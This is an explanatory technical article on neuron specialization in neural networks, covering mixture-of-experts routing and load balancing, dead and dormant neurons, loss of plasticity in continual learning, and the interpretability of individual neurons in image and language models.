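3. The neuron then turns in whichever direction makes this average larger in size. The average is a sum of one term per cluster. A direction that mixes several clusters can be an equilibrium, but an unstable one. The stable directions each lie in the plane of a single cluster, with weight on both μ_c and v_c.
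4. The neuron's starting direction therefore determines its cluster. All clusters are equally likely, and the neurons choose independently.

Independent choices waste neurons. With K clusters and m neurons, the expected number of clusters that no neuron picks is

K (1 − 1/K)^m

For 25 clusters and 100 neurons, the expected number of clusters with no neuron is 25 × 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 0.42. Each cluster gets four neurons on average, but there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one gets none. If the neurons could coordinate, 25 would be enough to cover every cluster, but without coordination it takes about 196 to have a 99 per cent chance of doing so. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a missed cluster is practically impossible.

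The theorem covers only the early phase, before the neurons influence each other. A missed cluster would leave its whole target in the residual, so a neuron might still turn towards it later. The proof is also about S, not M, so it doesn't guarantee that the neurons respond only to their clusters.

Specialization lets the network learn from fewer examples. The researchers compared their networks with the Recursive Feature Machine, a method that learns one set of important input directions for the whole dataset and then predicts from similar training examples. The networks and the Recursive Feature Machine did about equally well with one or two clusters. With 50 clusters, the Recursive Feature Machine was hardly better than a similar method that learns no features, because almost every direction matters in some cluster. The plain networks did better than both. With enough data, they also outperformed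 a version of the no-features method that was given the true cluster labels and fitted each cluster separately.

A second theorem supports this comparison. If the number of examples grows as K⁷, the error of the best-fitting network with suitably limited weights approaches zero as K grows. For the Recursive Feature Machine, no fixed power of K is enough. The exponent 7 is probably much larger than necessary, since the experiment used 500,000 examples with K = 25, and 25⁷ is about six billion. The theorem assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, which gradient descent may not do.

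### Experts that compete for inputs

In a mixture of experts, the architecture already separates the neurons into groups, called experts. The network uses each expert for only some inputs, and a router chooses the experts for each input. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) developed the idea from competitive learning by replacing each competing unit with a small network.

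Let d be the desired output, oᵢ the output of expert i and pᵢ the share that the router gives it. The obvious error is the squared difference between d and the weighted sum of the outputs. Each expert then learns to cancel the residual left by the others, and many experts end up contributing to every input. Jacobs and colleagues wanted each expert to produce the whole output by itself, so they used the error

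E = −log (p₁ exp(−½|d − o₁|²) + p₂ exp(−½|d − o₂|²) + …)

Suppose two experts have equal shares and miss the target by 2 and 3. Averaging their squared errors would give the worse expert a gradient 1.5 times as large as the better expert's. With the logarithmic error, the better expert's gradient is about eight times as large as the worse expert's. The better expert therefore improves faster on that input, and the router learns to give it a larger share.

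"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested the method on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, using four or eight experts that could each draw only one straight boundary. At first the router gave all experts equal weight, and they all moved towards the same compromise boundary. Then small differences between them grew, and different experts specialized in different pairs of vowels. This resembles the plateau in student networks, where neurons also become alike before they specialize. The mixtures reached the same accuracy as ordinary networks of similar size in about half as many passes through the data. In every run, only two or three experts remained in use.

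Unused experts did no harm here because the task needed only two or three. Large language models use mixtures of experts for a different reason, which is to store many more weights than they use for any one token. For each token, the router in a layer scores all the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process it. The others don't affect the output, so they receive no gradient from that token. An expert that is slightly better early on gets more tokens, improves faster and then gets still more. The rest get little training, which makes the router even less likely to choose them.

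### Keeping every expert in use

The most common remedy adds a balancing loss to the training objective:

αE (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_E P_E)

Here E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of the routing slots that expert i receives, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the loss. With four experts in perfect balance, the loss is α. If one expert has 70 per cent of both the slots and the probability, and the others have 10 per cent each, the loss is 2.08α. Its gradient lowers the router's probabilities for heavily used experts. But this gradient is added to the one from the main task, so some imbalance remains where it reduces the main task's loss.

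DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from 2024, made a second method popular. It adds a bias uᵢ to each expert's score when the router picks the experts, and changes it after every step:

uᵢ increases by η if expert i had less than its fair share of tokens, and decreases by η if it had more

The bias affects which experts the router selects but not how much weight their outputs get, and no gradient passes through it. DeSieno's conscience mechanism for competitive layers also used a bias, but its size was limited, so it could be too small to make a distant unit win. The router's bias keeps changing as long as the imbalance lasts. With η = 0.001, an unused expert closes a score gap of 0.1 in about 100 steps if its competitors' biases stay the same.

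Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, compared these methods and added their own, in which each bias changes in proportion to the size of the imbalance. They trained small language models on books and switched to computer code halfway through. Each token used an eighth of the experts. The results at the end of training with 64 experts per layer were:

| Method | Excess load of the busiest expert | Experts with under 1% of their fair share | Experts with under 25% | Perplexity |
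| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.08 | 16% | 45% | 3.30 |
| Balancing loss | 1.27 | 0.06% | 0.2% | 3.29 |
| Bias, fixed steps | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 3.31 |
| Bias, proportional steps | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 3.30 |

An excess load of 6.08 means that the busiest expert handled about seven times an equal share of the tokens, or nearly nine out of ten. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, was almost the same in all four cases. Leaving nearly half the experts undertrained therefore did not measurably worsen predictions in models of this size, although the researchers trained the unbalanced model only once. Balance still matters for speed, because experts often run on separate processors and the rest must wait for the busiest one.

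Fixed bias steps become less effective as the number of experts grows. In the same experiment, the excess load rose from 0.33 with 16 experts to 0.80 with 64. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) also reports that load imbalance under this method increased drastically with the number of experts.

### Whether balance costs specialization

Experts can in principle share the work equally and still specialize. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that a router can achieve perfect balance even when the experts' features are at right angles to each other. The proof doesn't show that training finds such a solution.

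How far experts can specialize by domain depends partly on which tokens the balancing loss covers. Suppose a layer has four experts and the training text is half code and half medicine. If two experts take all the code and the other two take all the medicine, each handles a quarter of the tokens. But in a small batch that contains only code, two experts handle every token, so a loss computed on that batch pushes code towards the medical experts. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) gives this as the reason early models such as OpenMoE could not develop experts for particular domains. Qwen3 computes the balance over a much larger batch, and DeepSeek-V3 balances the load with biases. According to the same paper, both approaches allow substantial specialization.

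Hou and Yurtsever measured this effect directly. They continued training OLMoE, a model with 64 experts per layer, with each balancing method. Then they calculated the mutual information, which is how much information a token's expert gives about its domain, using seven domains. It is 0 if every domain uses the experts in the same proportions and 1.95 if the expert always identifies the domain.

| Method | After training on mixed text | After training on code alone |
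| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.146 | 0.137 |
| Balancing loss | 0.135 | 0.110 |
| Bias, either kind | 0.145 | 0.074 |
| Bias, switched off for the measurement | 0.147 | about 0.110 |

The biases removed almost no information on mixed text but nearly half of it on code alone, where using the experts equally means spreading code over all of them. When the researchers switched the biases off, more than half of the lost information returned, so the router had kept most of its tendency to send certain tokens to certain experts. Perplexity on the older kind of text also fell by 2.6 per cent, which suggests that the experts worked better on the tokens the router sent them without the biases.

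In the last column, the balancing loss appears to remove less information than the other methods, but it also balanced the load much less. When it was strong enough to approach their balance, it removed more information than they did.

Balancing can also interfere when there are more experts than clusters. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) describes fitting 16 experts to artificial data generated by fewer true experts. Without a penalty for unequal use, the router used the equivalent of 6.1 experts when the true ones were equally common and 3.8 when they were not, almost exactly the right numbers. Adding the penalty made training fail more often, even when the true experts were equally common. A likely reason is that the penalty pushes the router to use all 16 experts, so it has to split groups of inputs that belong together.

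### What experts specialize in

Even without balancing, the mutual information in OLMoE was only about 7 per cent of its maximum, so the choice of expert is only weakly related to a token's broad domain. Researchers have disagreed about what experts specialise in. Hou and Yurtsever cite measurements from 2025 in which some OLMoE experts received almost all the tokens from certain domains or almost all occurrences of certain words. Others have found that routing depends mostly on the token's identity or grammatical role.

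*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts perform narrow operations that often occur in only one domain. For example, one expert in the ERNIE model handles words that join parts of a sentence, such as "and", "or" and "that". In the paper's examples, experts handle parts of words in early layers, syntax in middle layers, domain knowledge in deeper layers and formatting in the last layers.

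In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons inside the experts of six language models. They scored a neuron's importance for a domain by how much it contributed to the layer's output on text from that domain, including the weight the router gave its expert. They then selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons for each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of their selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance.

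These neurons cluster in certain experts. On average, 13 to 23 per cent of the experts had significantly more than their share of a given domain's exclusive neurons, and together they held 66 to 83 per cent of those neurons. These experts also received more tokens from that domain than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But they contained neurons for other domains as well, which explains how researchers can find that routing depends on the domain and yet find few experts that belong to a single domain.

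The format of the text mattered as well as its topic. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that the neurons selected for multiple-choice questions and for free text on the same subject overlapped by only 35 per cent on average, compared with more than 60 per cent within each format. They also found that the neurons' importance kept changing during pre-training even when the ranking of whole experts looked stable. Measurements of whole experts can therefore miss much of the specialization still developing inside them.

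### Groups that compete without a router

Neuron groups can also compete for inputs in a network that has no separate router. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of 512 neurons into four groups. For each image, their method keeps the group with the strongest overall activity and sets the activity of the other three to zero.

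As with experts, one group could win every image. To prevent this, the researchers turned the groups' activities into probabilities and added two terms to the loss. One favours a clear winner for each image, and the other favours equal use over the whole batch. Suppose there are two images and two groups:

| Probabilities for image 1 | Probabilities for image 2 | Clear winners | Equal use | Added loss |
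| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | yes | yes | −0.69 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | yes | no | 0 |
| ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | no | yes | 0 |

Neither term uses the class labels. Yet on photographs from 100 classes, the winning group carried far more information about the class than the most active group in an ordinary network did. The scores were 0.65 and 0.04, out of a possible 1.39. Accuracy was 57.8 per cent, about one point lower than the ordinary network's. Classes of the same general kind, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. A learned router gave similar results with four groups, but with 16 its accuracy fell to 51 per cent, compared with 57 for the competing groups.

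Removing a group is a harder test, and its results are mixed. In one layer, removing a group reduced accuracy on its own classes by 11 percentage points more than on other classes. An ordinary network divided in the same way showed almost the same difference. In the next layer, the difference was 18 points for the competing groups and 7 for the ordinary network, which is better evidence that the groups had specialized.

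Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a network with the same two loss terms but left all the groups on. They call this dense training, in contrast to sparse training, which uses one group at a time. The groups again came to respond most strongly to different classes. However, when they kept only the winning group on at test time, the network performed much worse than one trained sparsely. In dense training, the other groups can do part of the computation, so the group that responds most strongly to dogs may not be enough to recognize them by itself.

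Sparse training causes the reverse problem. In one run, switching on all the groups of a sparsely trained network lowered its accuracy from 58 to 54 per cent. With two layers divided into groups, accuracy fell from 59 to 36 per cent. The groups had never trained together, so they had not learned to produce outputs that add up correctly.

### When a plain network misses the clusters

Since neurons in a plain layer can find clusters, it may seem surprising that Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, proved that a plain network fails where a mixture of experts succeeds. The difference lies mainly in the data. In their task, the target in cluster c is

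y = f_c(w_c·x) + s_c g(w_g·x) + noise

The first term is the cluster's own rule, with direction w_c. The second is a rule that the clusters share, but each cluster weights it by a signed strength s_c, and these strengths add up to zero. With two clusters, for example, g might have weight +1 in one and −1 in the other.

A plain neuron starts with almost no overlap with the cluster centres, so it responds nearly equally to all the clusters. In its gradient, the contributions of the shared rule w_g therefore almost cancel, but those of the clusters' own rules w_c don't. The neuron aligns with one or more of the w_c, and after that its overlap with w_g can no longer grow.

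A mixture of experts avoids the cancellation in three steps:

1. Each expert happens to start with a neuron slightly closer to one cluster's w_c than to the others, and this neuron aligns with it first.
2. The router learns from these differences which expert does better on which inputs, and begins to separate the clusters by their centres.
3. Each expert now sees a single cluster. The shared rule has a constant sign there, so the expert can learn both rules.

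Chance matters in the first step, as it does in the plain layer. With C clusters, there must be at least on the order of C log C experts for every cluster to be likely to get one.

The two theories differ in several assumptions:

| | Abedsoltan and colleagues | Kawata and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule in each cluster | its own direction | its own direction, plus a shared one whose effects cancel |
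| Weights | output weights train along with input weights | input weights have fixed length, and the layers train in separate phases |
| What drives a neuron | the residual, which is close to the target at first | its correlation with the target |
| Result for a plain network | each neuron aligns with one cluster's centre and direction | neurons align with the clusters' own directions but miss the shared one |

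The plain network in Kawata and colleagues' theorem thus finds part of the structure. It fails on a signal that is visible only after the clusters are separated, and Abedsoltan and colleagues' data contain no such signal. The training rule may also matter. A neuron that follows its correlation with the target keeps moving toward the clusters' own rules even after other neurons have learned them. Ordinary training would remove those rules from the residual, leaving the shared one. A neuron that responded to only one cluster, like the ReGLU neurons above, would then receive the shared signal without the cancellation. Neither theorem covers that stage of training.

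## Dead and inactive neurons in deep networks

A ReLU neuron gets no gradient, and so stops learning, once its weighted sum is negative on all the data. This can happen without competition from other neurons, whereas an expert in a mixture-of-experts model can stop learning because other experts take all its inputs.

### How a ReLU neuron dies

A single large step of gradient descent can leave a neuron dead. Suppose a neuron has an output weight of 1, an input weight of 0.5 and no bias, and all its inputs are positive. For the input x = 2 it outputs 1, but the target is 0. The residual is −1, so one step changes the input weight by −2η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.3. With η = 0.5, it falls to −0.5, and the neuron is off for every positive input. Gradient descent then can't turn it back on, even if the target later becomes positive.

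Weight decay still acts on a dead neuron, but it can't revive the neuron if it shrinks the weights and the bias by the same factor, because the weighted sum then keeps its sign. Decaying only the bias can revive it, and Jermyn and colleagues used this method to bring neurons with strongly negative biases into use. Changes in earlier layers can also revive a neuron, unless it is in the first hidden layer. These layers keep training as long as some other neurons in the dead neuron's layer are active, and the earlier layers' outputs may shift until the dead neuron's weighted sum is positive for some input.

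Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, distinguish tentative from permanent neuron death. They call a network trainable if its number of permanently dead neurons is small enough for the task. According to *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), ReLUs are often inactive at individual training steps but rarely stay dead throughout training.

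A neuron that is almost always off learns slowly, since only a few examples give it a gradient. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, found that neurons can end up this way whatever their initial weights. In their image networks, neurons in layers without skip connections ended up active on less than half of the inputs, and this share tended to fall from the first layer to the last.

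Smoother activation functions still have some slope when a neuron's weighted sum is negative, but it can be too small to be useful. At a weighted sum of −5, the slope of SiLU is about −0.03, while that of GELU is about −0.000007, so a GELU neuron that far below zero is effectively dead.

### Networks that start dead

A neuron can also be dead before training. If it receives inputs from N ReLU neurons, it is dead whenever all N weights and its bias are negative. If the weights and bias are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of this is 1/2^(N+1), or one in 2,048 for ten inputs.

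Deep, narrow networks face a greater risk, because a single layer in which every neuron is off blocks the signal to all later layers. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, proved that a network with L layers, counting the output layer, and N neurons in each hidden layer starts out computing a constant with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − 2^(−N))^(L−1)

For ten layers, this bound is 92 per cent with two neurons per layer, 25 per cent with five and 0.9 per cent with ten. At any fixed width, the probability approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. No gradient-based method can fix a dead network, because training can only change its constant output.

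Lu and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training networks to fit y = |x|, which two ReLU neurons in one hidden layer can represent exactly. When the networks had ten layers with two neurons each, more than 90 per cent of 1,000 runs ended with a constant function. As a remedy, they initialize one randomly chosen weight or bias of each neuron, from the second layer onward, with a positive random number. This lowers the bound, but a deep enough network still dies.

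Layers in modern language models have thousands of neurons, so this kind of bad luck can't explain the dead neurons found in them. Most of those neurons must have died during training.

### Noise that pulls neurons to zero

Gradient noise can shrink a neuron to almost nothing even when the average gradient would make it grow. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, explain this for activation functions that output zero at zero, which include ReLU, GELU and tanh. If a neuron's input weights, bias and output weights are all zero, every training example gives it a zero gradient. Close to that point, both the average gradient and its random variation are roughly proportional to the size of the weights. For a single weight x, this gives

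dx = μx dt + σx dW

Here μ is the growth rate due to the average gradient, σ is the strength of the noise (not the activation function), and dW is a random step with mean 0 and variance dt.

The logarithm of x shows whether the weight typically grows or shrinks. A small change dx changes log x by about dx/x − ½(dx/x)². The average of dx/x is μ dt, and the average of (dx/x)² is σ² dt, so log x drifts at the rate

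μ − σ²/2

If this is negative, the weight collapses towards zero. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the drift is 0.1 − 0.125 = −0.025, although the average gradient favours growth. A cruder version of the same process multiplies the weight by either 1.6 or 0.6 at each step, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.1, but one step of each kind leaves only 0.96 of the original weight. In the continuous equation, the median weight has shrunk to 8 per cent of its initial size by time 100. The mean has grown about 22,000-fold, because a few lucky runs dominate it. (A real weight would leave the region where the equation holds long before that.)

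If one unit of time stands for a fixed total of learning rate times steps, σ² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size (the number of examples per step). Reducing the learning rate tenfold therefore reduces σ² from 0.25 to 0.025 and changes the drift to +0.0875. A collapsed neuron can then grow again because it is dormant rather than dead, but one that has shrunk a thousandfold needs about 79 units of time to recover.

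Random errors in the labels strengthen the effect. Ordinary sampling noise disappears once a network fits every example exactly, but if the labels receive fresh noise at every step, the gradients keep fluctuating. For a single neuron with one input weight and one output weight, Chen and colleagues proved that zero attracts the weights if

σ′(0) ηζ²/2 > |sum of xᵢyᵢ| / sum of xᵢ²

where ζ is the amplitude of the label noise and σ′(0) is the slope of the activation function at zero. The right-hand side measures the signal in the data. For a tanh neuron, σ′(0) is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a signal of 0.02, the neuron collapses if ζ exceeds 0.63.

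Noise can pull two neurons together in a similar way, where x is now the difference between their weights. Identical neurons receive identical updates from every example, so the noise in x is also zero when x is zero. The neurons don't have to become exactly equal, so this is consistent with the earlier proofs that small steps cannot merge them.

Chen and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical input and output weights in several layers. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. The effect of batch size was more complicated, so the ratio of learning rate to batch size doesn't fully predict the number of independent neurons in deep networks.

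Collapse can also improve accuracy on new data. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training loss and test accuracy levelled off after about 10,000 steps at a high learning rate. Continuing at that rate further reduced the number of independent neurons, and test accuracy was higher after the learning rate was lowered. Their analysis of linear networks suggests that this happens because noise suppresses weak patterns, which are more likely to be accidents of the training data. The experiments are consistent with this explanation, but longer training may also have helped in other ways.

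### Dead neurons in language models

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted dead neurons in OPT, a family of language models with ReLU neurons and between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as dead if it was never active across a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including code, mathematics and legal documents. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of neurons were dead. Larger models generally had more dead neurons, nearly all of them in the first half of the network. The model with 350 million parameters had none, possibly because it applies normalization after each block, while the others apply it before.

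GELU and SiLU rarely output exactly zero, so counting dead neurons in newer models requires a cut-off. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) examined the first, middle and last layers of several models and counted a neuron as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied two gated models trained with the Muon optimizer. They froze each model and accumulated gradients on new text. They counted a neuron as dead if its activity was below 5 per cent of the layer's median and, for both of its input weight vectors, its share of Muon's update was below 1 per cent of the average.

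| Model | Neurons | Layers counted | Dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-66B | ReLU | some early layers | over 70% |
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | first | 23% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | first | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5 | SiLU, gated | first | at most 0.05% |
| Rnj-1 | GELU, gated | all | 1.1% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | gated | first | 29% |

Singh and Sajjad attribute the low counts in Llama, Mistral and Qwen to SiLU. Their cut-off may account for part of the difference. At a weighted sum of −3, SiLU outputs −0.14, which is outside the cut-off, while GELU outputs only −0.004. Gating alone doesn't protect neurons either, as the two models trained with Muon show.

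Dewulf and colleagues attribute neuron deaths under Muon to how it divides its update among neurons. For example, if three neurons share one input and have gradients of 1, 1 and 0.01, Muon rescales this column of gradients to length 1. The updates are then 0.71, 0.71 and 0.007, so the third neuron still learns 100 times more slowly than the others. A neuron that receives small updates contributes little to the output, so its gradients stay small.

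This can happen only when a layer has more neurons than inputs, because otherwise Muon gives every neuron an update of the same length. Laguna-XS.2 fits the explanation. Its first layer is an ordinary wide one, while its later layers consist of small experts with fewer neurons than inputs, and Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in those experts. They measured the models only after training, so they could not observe the neurons dying.

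### Dead or merely rare

A neuron that never responds in a test may still respond to something the test didn't include. Suppose an OPT neuron is active on one token in ten million. If these tokens are scattered at random, the neuron has about a one-in-seven chance of never activating in a test of 20 million tokens. Yet it would have been active about 18,000 times during OPT's training on 180 billion tokens. Voita and colleagues accept that some of their dead neurons may detect such rare patterns. They suggest that early layers mostly handle simple features, such as particular words, so a large model has enough neurons there for some to be dedicated to individual features.

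Rare features are a less likely explanation for the dead neurons in Rnj-1. Dewulf and colleagues tested the model on four collections of text (two from the web, one of code and one of mathematics), and more than 99 per cent of the dead neurons were the same in all four. A neuron reserved for code or mathematics should have been active in at least one.

### Pruning dead neurons or preventing them

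Removing a truly dead neuron saves computation without changing the network's output on the data. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pruned neurons during training as soon as they became inactive, and the performance of their game-playing networks didn't get worse. The share of neurons that could be removed varies widely, from about 1 per cent of the hidden neurons in Rnj-1 to most of the neurons in some layers of OPT-66B.

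It is less clear how much a model would gain if those neurons had stayed alive. Dewulf and colleagues compared Muon with two modified versions that prevent neuron death. The simpler one, U-NorMuon, gives each neuron an update of equal length. The other, Aurora, does this while changing the rest of Muon's update less. On eight benchmarks, the average scores were:

| Model size | Muon | U-NorMuon | Aurora |
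| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 340 million parameters | 45.6 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.2 |

U-NorMuon eliminated the dead neurons but scored slightly lower than Muon in the larger model. Most of Aurora's advantage in that model comes from one test of general knowledge, on which it scored 9.1 points higher. But Aurora's advantage over Muon grew as the layers became wider, as one would expect if Aurora uses neurons that would otherwise be wasted.

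Dead neurons are poor spare capacity because ordinary training can't put them to use, as it can with dormant neurons. This matters most when a network has to keep learning.

### When the task keeps changing

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from the rewards its actions bring. Its training targets depend partly on its own predictions, so they change as it learns. Sokar and colleagues studied networks that play Atari video games. They divided each neuron's average absolute activation by the average for its layer, and called the neuron "dormant" if the result was at or below a threshold. A dormant neuron is inactive, but its weights need not be small. The share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training, and most of them stayed dormant.

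Further experiments pointed to the changing targets:

- On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the share of inactive neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the labels, it jumped at each shuffle.
- A game-playing network that trained on a fixed set of recorded games still developed more inactive neurons, although its inputs no longer changed. With fixed random targets as well, the share fell.

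A likely reason is that each change of target brings back a large residual and large gradients, which can push more neurons below zero. Other activation functions reduced the problem only slightly.

Pruning a network's inactive neurons did not hurt its performance while it continued with the same game, but the network had become worse at learning. When Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many inactive neurons to imitate a better player, it did worse than a network with new random weights. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inactive neurons, because the rest of the network's weights also differed.

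Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found a similar decline in image classifiers. They trained a network to tell two classes of image apart, then trained it on thousands of new pairs, one after another. Accuracy was as high as 88 per cent on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the network did about as well as a linear one or worse. In another test, they added classes five at a time. With all 100 classes, the network was 5 per cent less accurate than one trained from scratch, and many of its neurons were active on less than 1 per cent of inputs.

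### Restarting neurons

Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, gives inactive neurons new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero. The reset neurons don't affect the output at first but can learn. ReDo improved scores across 17 Atari games and prevented the collapse that otherwise occurred with more updates per game step.

Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, restarts neurons in the same way but chooses them differently. It tracks a running average of

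|activation| × sum of the absolute output weights

and restarts the neurons for which this is lowest. The difference matters for neurons like those that lost to a faster rival in Wang's experiment, which were strongly active but had output weights near zero. ReDo would keep them, and continual backpropagation would restart them. A restarted neuron also has a score of zero, so the method protects it for a set number of updates. In a layer of 512 neurons, one restart about every 200 updates was enough to prevent the loss of accuracy in the test with 100 classes.

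Weight decay also helped in many of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, even though it can't revive a dead ReLU neuron. It keeps weights small, which may make it easier for later training steps to change what the neurons respond to.

Restarts do not always solve the problem. When Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) repeated the test with 100 classes in *Load Balancing Neurons*, ReDo left 62 per cent of neurons inactive, compared with 50 per cent under ordinary training. On the pairs of image classes, ReDo removed most dead neurons but left many that were active on nearly every input. A ReLU that is always on passes along its weighted sum unchanged, so it adds no nonlinearity. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) also tracks such neurons separately, because a measure of low activity misses them.

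*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that ReDo is less effective in newer network designs. It argues that activity shows how strongly a neuron responds now, not how well it can still learn, and proposes measuring gradients instead.

Robine and colleagues try to prevent the problem rather than repair it. They add an offset to each neuron's weighted sum and adjust it after every batch:

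- If the neuron has been active on too few inputs, the offset rises by 0.001.
- If it has been active on too many, the offset falls by 0.001.

This method resembles the router biases that keep experts in use. A target of 50 per cent worked best, and it produced more accurate networks than restarting neurons did in both image tests. In the test with 100 classes, these networks also outperformed networks trained from scratch at each stage. With this method, ReLU went from the weakest of three activation functions to joint strongest with leaky ReLU, ahead of GELU.

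The target has a drawback for interpreting the neurons, because a neuron that is active on half of all inputs can't be a detector for a rare feature. Földiák's competitive layer used a similar rule, but its target rate could be much lower.

*SingularClip* (2026) lists inactive neurons as one of several mechanisms by which networks lose the ability to learn. Another is that weights can grow until training steps of the usual size hardly change the network. In the test with 100 classes, however, Robine and colleagues found that the networks with the most inactive neurons had the smallest weights, because weight decay shrinks a dead neuron's weights and no gradient opposes it.

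How much plasticity a network loses also depends on how suddenly the task changes. Dohare and colleagues' image tests switch abruptly from one set of classes to the next. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the loss is less of a problem when the change is gradual.

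## Neurons in trained image and language models

A dead neuron is easy to describe, but describing a live one requires working out what it responds to. Until recently, most researchers thought this was hopeless for all but a few neurons in a large model. Their standard example, neuron 55 in layer 4e of the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues scored the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the search for explanations and found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. The usual explanation was superposition, as in the small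 autoencoders. If so, a neuron's mixture of features would be almost arbitrary, and researchers would have to separate the features before interpreting them, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, rejects this explanation in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that people can read most neurons in modern networks directly.

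### Retraining InceptionV1

In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were now easy to interpret, so a shortage of neurons can't have been the main problem. Cammarata blames faults in the old architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made those layers look worse than they were. Better tools alone don't solve the problem, because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained.

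Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while larger versions have neurons for specific kinds. The features that share a neuron are therefore related, unlike those in Elhage and colleagues' small autoencoders. Their artificial features were independent of each other, so a network with too few neurons for all of them had no broader concept to represent instead.

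*推翻一切！* (Gao, 2026), a report on the essay for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes a harsher test. Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No connection bypasses this layer, so all the information had to pass through the ten neurons. Each was readable but broad. One responded to curves and loops in general and replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Two others covered many kinds of circular shape.

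This result is evidence against arbitrary mixing, but it doesn't quite rule out superposition. Ten readable neurons could still together represent more than ten features if later layers use faint differences in the neurons' activity, for example to recover the angle of a curve. Testing this would require measuring how accurately a decoder can recover such features, as Shi and colleagues' packing degree does.

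Cammarata also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron. Researchers had studied such neurons by generating an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training set contains many cats and dogs, so this procedure tends to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron would activate without them. According to Gao, Cammarata kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what makes the neuron's activity most negative. The neuron turned out to respond to V shapes, including pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels make its activity more negative.

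Cammarata and Chris Olah had also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Under the new interpretation, those neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, which helps in recognizing both cars and dogs.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025), by contrast, finds that principal components describe AlexNet, another early image classifier, more completely than neurons do and are easier to understand. Principal components are the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. AlexNet predates the architectural improvements that Cammarata tested, so the two results could both be right.

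### Counting the jobs of a neuron

Many current language models use gated neurons, which can be strongly active in either a positive or a negative direction. Cammarata counts these two directions, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet explain the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. The 90 per cent figure would be lower for whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

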